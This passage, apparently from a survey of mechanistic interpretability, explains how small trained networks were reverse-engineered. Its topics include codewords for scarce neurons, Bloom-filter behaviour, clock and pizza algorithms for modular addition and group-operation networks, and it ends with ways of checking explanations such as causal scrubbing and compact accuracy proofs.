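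Further combinations show where the remaining 13% comes from:

| Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| Trained codewords, every weight fitted | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained from scratch | Scaled pseudoinverse throughout training | 1.05 |
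| Taken from the trained network | Scaled pseudoinverse, inserted afterwards | 1.15 |

Freeing either set of weights alone closes more than half of the gap, but only freeing both closes all of it. The last two rows differ because the trained input weights are adapted to the trained output weights, so replacing one set without the other hurts performance more than training with a pseudoinverse from the start.

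The exact sizes of the large input weights are only partly explained. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, perhaps because the network compensates for their heavier use, and the number of codewords accounts for about 67% of the variation. However, the best-fitting weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, so something else must influence them. The small deviations of the output weights from a pseudoinverse are also unexplained.

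It is also unclear how well the explanation applies to networks of other sizes. A network with ten times as many features and neurons also spread its errors evenly, with a value of 0.06 compared to 0.031 for the original network on the same scale. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether the larger network used codewords.

### A trained Bloom filter

At about the same time, Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found codewords in a network with a different task. Its input is a mixture of a few tokens from a large vocabulary, each with a random positive strength. The network has to ignore the strengths and give equal probability to every token in the mixture and none to the others.

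Gibson explains the network as an approximate Bloom filter, a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. Each item has a codeword, which is a fixed group of positions in a list. Storing a set switches on the positions of all its items, and an item counts as present if all its positions are on. For example, storing the codewords {1, 4, 7} and {2, 4, 8} switches on positions 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8. An item with the codeword {1, 2, 5} correctly counts as absent because position 5 is off. But an item with the codeword {1, 2, 8} counts as present even though it was never stored. A Bloom filter can make this mistake, but it never misses an item in the set.

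The trained network has the same parts. Its input weights split into two groups, which give each token a codeword. The hidden layer makes each codeword position count about the same whether one token or several switched it on. Large output weights connect each token to the neurons of its own codeword, without exception.

The best evidence for this explanation is that it predicts the network's mistakes, not just its correct answers. Usually the network divides nearly all the probability equally among the right tokens. In rare cases it also gives one wrong token about the same probability as each right one. In the case that Gibson examined, the active positions completely covered the wrong token's codeword. Tokens with one uncovered position got a small share of the probability.

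Interference in the network with 50 neurons causes small errors on many outputs at once, whereas the Bloom filter network is almost exactly right most of the time and occasionally clearly wrong. Overlap between the codewords of the tokens in a mixture even helps the Bloom filter, because fewer positions are then active and false matches become less likely.

The two explanations have similar gaps. In both networks, the large input weights vary for reasons that nobody fully understands, and the trained network does better than the designed version. Gibson's analysis of the weights also predicts less uniform probabilities than the network produces. But the two networks learned codewords independently, although one had to estimate a strength and the other had to ignore it, which suggests that codewords are a common solution when neurons are scarce.

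### Reading logic from the weights

Feature channel coding, a method from 2025, applies the same idea to networks that compute logical formulas. It uses only the weights and biases to look for sets of neurons, called channels, that different inputs share. Its developers used it to fully explain several small trained networks.

A made-up network with four inputs and five neurons shows how such a reading works. Each input is 0 or 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. The output adds up the five activations and is "yes" if the sum is above 2. The input weights are:

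| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B share three neurons, so they form one channel, and C and D form another. With a bias of −1, one input is not enough to activate a channel, so each channel computes an AND. A fully active channel adds at least 3 to the sum, which is above the output's threshold of 2, so either channel is enough for a "yes" and the network computes "(A and B) or (C and D)".

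Neuron 3 belongs to both channels and also fires for A together with C, which is not part of the formula. Someone who studied this neuron alone would find six pairs of inputs that activate it and no concept that they share. The false signal doesn't make the network's output wrong, because when only A and C are present, the other four neurons are inactive and the sum is 1, which is below the threshold.

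This kind of reading works best when large and small weights form separate groups, as they do in the 50-neuron network. If the weights spread out continuously, there is no obvious way to decide which neurons belong to a channel.

A trained network can also use more than one method. In *computation in superposition two handcrafted models*, a network trained to memorize pairs of names only partly used the predicted superposition mechanism. Other neurons used a trick that doesn't need superposition, and two such neurons can memorize any number of pairs. So a channel that fits some of the weights doesn't necessarily explain the whole network.

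### Back to the decoders of 2022

None of these results explains the mostly polysemantic decoders, although they do show that polysemantic neurons are no obstacle to explanation in themselves. The decoders differ from the network with 50 neurons in ways that matter:

| | Mostly polysemantic decoders | Network with codewords |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per feature | 2 | 0.5 |
| Features that activate a typical polysemantic neuron | Most of 512 | About 11 of 100 |
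| Input | 64 mixtures of the 512 features | Each feature separately |
| Loss | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |

The decoders did not need to share neurons, so a code for using scarce neurons efficiently does not explain why they did. Their input also makes clean codewords difficult. In the network with 50 neurons, each neuron has a separate weight for every feature, which training can set to 0.34 or −0.02. A decoder neuron has only 64 input weights to determine its responses to all 512 features, so it cannot respond strongly to an arbitrary set of features and equally weakly to the rest.

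In the closest experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compressed their 100 features into 50 dimensions before passing them to the neurons. The errors were less even than before, at 0.20 instead of 0.031, and the researchers did not look for codewords in this version.

The dense AND network resembles the decoders more, since every neuron contributes to every output. This similarity suggests that the polysemantic neurons might provide many different mixtures, which the output weights combine to produce each feature. In that case, individual neurons would have no meaning to discover, and the explanation would lie in the output weights.

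Freezing a decoder's first layer at its random starting weights and training only the second would test this. If the loss stayed about the same, the first layer would not need to learn anything specific. If the loss rose, training must have arranged the neurons in some useful way that the 2022 attempts missed.

The neurons' positive biases are another starting point, because they suggest that the group partly computes a linear copy, as in the solved decoders. But a linear copy removes only about an eighth of the squared error. Since the mostly polysemantic decoders match the loss of the monosemantic ones, their polysemantic neurons must also determine nonlinearly which features are present. Jermyn and colleagues did not split these networks by bias. Doing so would show how much of the output remains unexplained after subtracting the linear part.

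## What has been recovered from networks trained on modular arithmetic?

Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as a feature, and networks trained on modular addition are an unusually clear example. One of their neurons can fire for thousands of pairs of numbers that seem unrelated, yet a single frequency accounts for most of its behavior. Researchers have reverse-engineered these networks in stages since 2022, and several explanations that seemed complete turned out to have gaps.

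### Addition on a circle

Adding two numbers modulo p means dividing their sum by p and keeping the remainder. Clocks work this way with p = 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer with four attention heads followed by one layer of 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 113. The network receives two numbers, a and b, scores each of the 113 possible answers c, and outputs the c with the highest score. Each number is a separate symbol with its own list of 128 learned values, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5.

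The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized the answers to these pairs and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. Memorized answers don't help with unseen pairs, so the network must have learned a general procedure.

That procedure places the numbers on a circle. The number a goes to the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. After p steps one has gone around the circle exactly k times, so a sum and its remainder modulo p always land on the same point. The network then works as follows:

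1. It looks up the position of each number on the circle, which is (cos wa, sin wa) for a and (cos wb, sin wb) for b.
2. It combines them into the position of the sum:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. It compares this position with that of every possible answer c:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

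Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 sits at (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas in step 2 give (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2. The scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
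| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to find the correct answer, but that answer scores only 0.38 higher than the nearest wrong answers. With two frequencies, the gap grows to 1.60, because answers that are close together on one circle are further apart on the other.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. But the same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, used different sets of three or four frequencies.

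Steps 1 and 3 need only stored values and weighted sums. The multiplication in step 2 is harder, since a ReLU neuron has no direct way of multiplying its inputs. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same project, give an approximation that shows how it can still be done:

max(0, 0.5 + cos u + cos v) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695·cos u + 0.695·cos v + 0.43·cos u·cos v

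The last term is the product the network needs, and it appears only because the ReLU is nonlinear. The other terms have to cancel when the output weights combine many neurons. The attention heads also help, because they multiply values by weights that depend on the input. Two of the four heads compute products of this kind, each at one frequency.

### Is a neuron with one frequency polysemantic?

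Nanda and Lieberum wrote out the activation of one neuron, number 0, as a formula. With C and S for the cosine and sine at frequency 42, it is approximately

109 − 39·(C(a) + C(b)) − 76·(S(a) + S(b)) + 36·(C(a)·S(b) + S(a)·C(b)) − 10·C(a)·C(b) + 38·S(a)·S(b)

This accounts for more than 90% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Putting in a few pairs of numbers gives:

| a and b | Sum modulo 113 | Activation from the formula |
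|---|---|---|
| 26 and 61 | 87 | 337 |
| 61 and 96 | 44 | 337 |
| 27 and 60 | 87 | 36 |
| 62 and 62 | 11 | 5 |

The neuron responds most when both inputs lie in one part of the circle for frequency 42. On this circle, 26, 61 and 96 are neighbors, at 239, 242 and 245 degrees, while 62 is far from them, at 16 degrees. The pattern is not visible from the numbers alone. The neuron responds strongly to 26 with 61, but hardly at all to 27 with 60, which have the same sum.

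The neuron is highly polysemantic if the features are individual numbers or pairs of numbers, but it concerns only one feature if that feature is position on the circle for frequency 42. The second description is more useful because removing these positions shows that the network computes with them. Even so, the neuron does not represent one simple quantity, because its formula mixes several waves of the same frequency. Only a group of neurons gives the position of a + b.

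For 433 of the network's 512 neurons (84.6%), a formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation. The output weights are also divided by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons that belong to frequency 14 affect the scores almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

That leaves 79 neurons that do not fit so well. In a footnote, Nanda and Lieberum describe a sixth group, in addition to the five with a frequency. The neurons in this group have no particular frequency, and they always fire, so their ReLUs have no effect. The footnote does not give their number, but they probably account for some of the 79.

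Nanda and Lieberum were not sure why neurons that stay active and compute a linear function are useful. The remaining polysemantic neurons of the feature decoder behave the same way. In networks trained on modular arithmetic, such neurons might pass on products that the attention heads have already computed, since that takes no further multiplication. This is only a guess, but one could test it by calculating the effective linear map of these neurons as a group.

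### Removing frequencies

The formulas describe the activations well, but that alone does not show that the network relies on them. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced parts of the network with their idealized versions. The original loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, while random guessing would give about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
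| Keep only the parts of the activations that depend on the position of a + b | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the 10 directions in which the output weights read the neurons | 5.27 |

The 10 directions are a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Without them, the network did worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. The other four networks gave similar results.

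The improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the network was already almost always right with great confidence, but they show that the discarded parts contributed nothing useful. The first row, however, leaves the other 79 neurons in place, so it does not show that the network could do without them.

Knowing the frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues track the algorithm as it formed. They measured the loss during training with only the five frequencies and again without them. The algorithm grew steadily from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy then jumped when weight decay removed the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of this way of tracking training.

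### The clock and the pizza

A network can add correctly without the multiplication of positions in step 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms. They call the one described above the "clock". The other, the "pizza", appeared when they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally. The neurons then receive only the average of the two positions, which is the midpoint of the line between them.

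The example with p = 7 shows why the midpoint is enough. Three pairs whose sum is 2 modulo 7 have these midpoints at frequency 1:

| Pair | Distance from the center | Direction | Twice the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 0.90 | 231° | 103° |
| 6 and 3 | 0.22 | 231° | 103° |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | 51° | 103° |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the center, though not all on the same side. Doubling their directions removes this difference, because directions half a turn apart become a full turn apart and therefore identical. The number 2 sits at 103 degrees. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like pizza slices, which explains the name.

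The distance from the center remains in the result. For a single frequency, the two algorithms give these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

In the pizza algorithm, the scores have an extra factor that depends on the difference between a and b. If the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, as 6 and 3 are, their midpoint is close to the center and all scores are close to zero. The network compensates by using additional frequencies, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

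Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. They divided how much the right answer's score varied among pairs of numbers with the same difference by how much it varied overall. This ratio is low if the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer.

The second test measured how the scores respond to small changes in the positions of a and b. In the pizza algorithm, the scores depend only on the average of the two positions, so the same change to either one has the same effect. The similarity of the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one.

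With only one circle left in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%.

Both networks answer every pair correctly when intact, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Small design choices can determine which algorithm appears. Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed ordinary attention into fixed attention and saw a fairly sharp transition from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. In wider networks, the transition occurred at a larger share of ordinary attention.

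Some networks use neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for whether the numbers were arranged in a circle. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to later work.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

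In their pizza explanation, Zhong and colleagues did not show how a layer of ReLU neurons doubles the direction of the midpoint. They knew that it does because they had run every pair of inputs through the network and looked at the result. Nanda and colleagues had likewise described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not why those inputs lead to those outputs.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found the missing step by comparing each neuron's input weights with its output weights. They studied a pizza network with 512 neurons and four frequencies, trained on addition modulo 59. As in the earlier networks, most neurons had a single frequency. Each neuron also had an input phase φ, an angle that determines which midpoints activate it most, and an output phase of almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

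For one frequency, and leaving aside the distance factor, a neuron with phase φ therefore contributes

max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

to the score of answer c. Adding this up over many evenly spread phases approximates an integral, the area under a curve. This integral has an exact solution:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs once around the circle, from −π to π. The right side is the score that the algorithm needs. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area, and its phase determines where the rectangle stands.

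A small calculation shows that 12 neurons are enough to approximate the area roughly. For the right answer, the exact area is always 0.67. With six evenly spaced neurons, the sum of the rectangles varies between 0.52 and 0.91, depending on a + b. With 12, it stays between 0.64 and 0.72. The network has far more neurons than that. At frequency 12, the average gap between phases was 0.054, which corresponds to about 116 neurons.

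This explains why studying a single neuron reveals so little. The result exists only in the total across neurons. No single neuron computes the sum or doubles an angle, and any neuron could be replaced by another with nearly the same phase.

Yip and colleagues then used the integral to bound the neurons' error. They split the ReLU into a linear half, which integrates to zero, and an absolute-value half, which accounts for the whole integral. The slope of the second half's curve is never steeper than 2, so the height of a rectangle can be off by at most twice the distance to the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases, plus a small allowance for phases that do not double exactly, gives an error bound that holds for all inputs. Computing it takes one pass through the neurons instead of running the network on every pair of inputs.

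| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

These errors are relative to the size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more would be uninformative. The bounds are below 1 but at least ten times the actual errors. They assume that all errors add up, whereas the error from a stretch of the curve with too many rectangles partly cancels the error from a neighboring stretch with too few. Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate that cancellation efficiently, so part of the network's accuracy remains unexplained.

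Of 151 networks trained from different starting weights, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron that had a frequency. Counting each frequency in these 100 networks as a separate case, all measured errors were below 0.1 in 82% of cases.

The same work also solved the puzzle of why the overall scores of this supposed pizza network fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula (98% of the variation explained, compared to 86%). The absolute-value half of the ReLU alone fit the pizza formula better (99%, compared to 85% for the clock formula).

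The difference comes from weak second frequencies in the neurons. A neuron's second frequency is usually twice its main one, and it adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

to the scores. This term is positive when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, exactly where the pizza is weakest. If its strength is 0.4, for example, the factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) stays between 0.4 and about 0.7 for every pair, instead of ranging from 0 to 1. The scores then look much like those of a clock, although the neurons mainly carry out the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but thought that they played no significant role in the final predictions. A description that treats each neuron as having only one frequency, and discards the rest as noise, would miss this correction.

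### Two explanations of the same network

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks, which involve combining two elements of a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, where every combination can be undone. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

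Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine elements of several groups, and proposed that they all use the same algorithm. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the clock's score.

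The neurons in their main network for five cards fell into clear groups. Seven corresponded to the sign of a rearrangement, which records whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another 119 corresponded to a representation by 4 × 4 matrices, and the other two never fired.

About 77% of the variation in the 119 neurons' activations reflected the two inputs separately, and only 11% reflected the product ρ(ab). Yet removing the first part did not change the loss, while removing the second raised it from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Describing these neurons by what they mostly respond to would therefore describe activity that does not affect the network's performance.

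In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for five and six cards with the same kind of network, but concluded instead that the network sorts rearrangements into cosets. These are sets such as "all rearrangements that move the card in position 5 to position 1".

One of their example neurons works as follows. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the card in position 5 to position j, and the second moves the card in position i to position 1. The neuron adds up two values:

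| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value for i | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when i = j, that is, when the two rearrangements together move the card from position 5 to position 1. If the neuron fires, the card must end up in a position other than 1. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the neuron also doesn't fire for many pairs that move the card elsewhere. A second neuron with opposite values fires for those pairs. With enough such neurons, the network can rule out every wrong position for every card.

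This neuron fires for 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, and the pairs that activate it have no obvious similarity. Like neuron 0 in the addition network, it looks polysemantic until one finds the right description.

Both groups had experiments supporting their explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both had described individual neurons correctly, but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the ReLUs perform multiplication. The coset explanation did not constrain the weights tightly enough. Many choices of values give a sum of zero in the right cases, but some of them also give sums near zero in the wrong ones.

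Wu and colleagues start their explanation with a set of arrows that the matrices of a representation only exchange with one another. With three cards, these can be the arrows A, B and C of the triangle from the section on superposition, since each rearrangement of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the triangle onto itself. With five cards, they are five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of arrows, so a full set for five cards takes 25 neurons.

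What a neuron reads from each input depends only on where the rearrangement, or its reverse, moves one of the arrows. This produces the cosets. All the arrows belong to the same representation, which produces the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues saw. After some relabeling, the score of an answer becomes

−Σ (b · Mb′) · max(0, r·(b − b′))

where the sum runs over all pairs of arrows b and b′, r is a fixed direction, and the matrix M measures how the answer differs from the right one. For the right answer, M changes nothing. The product b·Mb′ is then largest when b and b′ are the same arrow, but in those cases the second factor is zero, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties. With the triangle and a direction r that points 30 degrees from A towards B, the right answer scores 1.73 and the best wrong one 0.43.

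This also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Two representations of the five-card group both use 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learned one much more often. The smallest set of arrows for the common one has five members and takes 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other has ten and would take 100.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. They ran the programs on 100 networks trained on five cards, all of them fully accurate. The program based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The program based on arrows guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them and took about a third of the time needed to try all inputs.

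For roughly half of the networks, however, the guarantee from the arrows was also 0%. Many of these networks visibly departed from the explanation, because the direction r varied between neurons or because some pairs of arrows had no neuron. So the new explanation is well supported for about half of the networks and incomplete for the others. A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is in its favor, because the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

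Stander and colleagues tested their coset explanation by intervening on the network's activations. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true and found effects in the same direction, so the earlier experiments could not settle whether the explanation was correct.

### A common algorithm for modular addition

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the apparently different solutions networks learn for modular addition are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

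The ordinary theorem identifies a number by its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and 8 is the only number in both cosets.

This can't work exactly for 113, because 113 is prime, but it can work approximately. At frequency 42, numbers 35 apart land at almost the same point on the circle, because 35 × 42 is 1,470, one more than a multiple of 113. The numbers 26, 61 and 96, to which neuron 0 responded strongly, are spaced 35 apart. They seem to be what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset, a group of numbers that land close together at one frequency. Another frequency separates them, and a few frequencies combined leave only one possible answer.

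According to McCracken and colleagues, neurons activate only on such approximate cosets, both in transformers and in networks without attention. Their theory also predicts that the number of necessary features grows only with the logarithm of the modulus when a network has more than one hidden layer or learns its own positions for the numbers. Their experiments confirmed this.

The clock and the pizza share an abstract plan, in which each frequency narrows down the answer and the sum of the scores selects it. But they use different operations and have different weak spots, which is why Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart. The many networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles would be a harder test for a universal algorithm.

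## How can a recovered algorithm be checked?

Experiments supported two explanations of the networks that combine rearrangements of cards, but both were incomplete. This can happen because most experiments test only part of an explanation. A recovered algorithm specifies what information each part of a network carries and how the parts combine, and it implies that nothing else matters much. An explanation can fit the neurons' activity well and still be wrong about any of these points.

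### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because some of the many measurements matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In one example, a simple classifier used the activations of a language model with random weights to separate positive from negative film reviews better than chance. Searches for circuits have also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

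One safeguard is to repeat the analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If the trained network gives a clearer result than 20 random copies, luck is an unlikely explanation, since a 21st random copy would come first only one time in 21. This rules out explanations that would fit any network, but not wrong explanations of a trained one. Other tests go further, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

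| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collect inputs that activate a neuron | The neuron responds to them | Whether the network uses the neuron |
| Ablate neurons | The output depends on them | What information they carry |
| Swap activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent | The explanation names the information that matters | Errors on rare inputs, or a closely correlated property |
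| Rebuild the weights from the explanation, as with the designed codewords | The algorithm is good enough to do the task | Whether the trained network works the same way |
| Prove a minimum accuracy from the weights | The network is at least this accurate over all inputs | Accuracy that the explanation cannot account for |

Replacing neurons' activations with those from another input can reveal more than setting them to zero, as an experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* shows. A small language model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from a different capital question changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly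 the same for every question. Zeroing the neurons had removed a constant signal that the model relied on, not stored facts about capitals.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing turns an explanation into a rule about which activations one can swap without changing the output. Its developers tried it on a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The network is right on 99.99% of random strings.

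From earlier work, the developers believed that the network carries out two tests:

- **Count:** the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Order:** reading from right to left, the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones.

In this hypothesis, a head in the first layer calculates the share of opening parentheses between each position and the end of the string. The neurons in the first two layers turn these shares into yes-or-no results for a count test and an order test. Two later heads pass on the count result, and another passes on the order result.

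Suppose the network has to classify "(())". Causal scrubbing then works as follows:

1. Each count head gets the activation it has on a random string with the same result on the count test, such as "())(".
2. The order head gets the activation it has on a random string with the same result on the order test, such as "()))".
3. Everything that the hypothesis considers unimportant gets its activations from another random string.

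Neither of the two example strings is balanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "balanced".

The intact network had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling its answers among the strings raised the loss to 4.30. The developers used these values as the ends of a scale, on which a hypothesis recovers 100% if the loss stays at 0.0003 and 0% if it rises to 4.30.

| Hypothesis | Loss after swapping | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
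|---|---|---|---|
| Two count heads and an order head | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| In addition, the order head reads a separate result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a corrected formula for the shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Full explanation, including how the count heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

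The first hypothesis was wrong about strings like ")(()", which have equal counts but start with a closing parenthesis. A plot of each head's effect on the answer showed that a count head often treats such strings as unbalanced. Adding a check for a closing parenthesis at the start to the hypothesis raised the recovered share to 93%. The original score of 88% would not have revealed the problem, because the true property and the assumed one usually agree.

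The drop to 77% exposed another error. This version swaps up to 40 activations separately, and a single false alarm can make the order head signal that the string is unbalanced. Many false alarms occurred because the first-layer head also gives some weight to the parentheses before each position, which the developers' formula had left out. Correcting the formula raised the figure to 84%.

The percentages are harder to interpret than the errors. One version of the hypothesis, which claimed that the count heads depend on the first-layer head, recovered 88%. When the developers replaced that head's output with its output on a random string, the network still recovered 84%, so only four points of the score supported the claimed dependence.

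The scale also makes the explanation look better than it is. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so always giving a 26% chance results in a loss of about 0.57. The full explanation scores 72%, but its loss is 1.22, more than twice as high. One of the developers later acknowledged that it does worse than a constant guess. Its accuracy was still 82%, compared to 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so the explanation does capture part of the algorithm. Its mistakes raise the loss so much because the network makes them with great confidence.

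Random swaps can make a hypothesis look better than it is. When the developers made more specific claims about the order head's inputs, the score rose from 77% to 84%, although a stricter hypothesis should be harder to satisfy. The score rose because each input now combined activations from several strings, which diluted the false alarms. The developers suggested adding an adversary who chooses the most damaging swaps the hypothesis allows.

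### Proving accuracy from the weights

A compact proof also makes worst-case assumptions, but about everything the explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests the idea on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no ReLU neurons, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

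The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 5, 20, 23, 22, the number 23 gets about 76% of the weight, 22 gets 22%, 20 gets 2%, and 5 gets almost nothing, so the output is 23.

Each proof has a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights, and an argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. A proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program needs. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a high minimum accuracy.

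Running the network on all 17 million inputs gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. The first shortcut relies on attention computing a weighted average. If the network is right for (5, 5, 23, 22), (20, 20, 23, 22) and a few similar inputs, it must also be right for (5, 20, 23, 22), so the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

The program can save more computation by treating all numbers well below the largest as one group and using the group's worst case each time. It can also simplify the table of attention scores for all pairs of numbers. The table's largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so a rank-one matrix approximates it closely.

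| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the path around the head | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |

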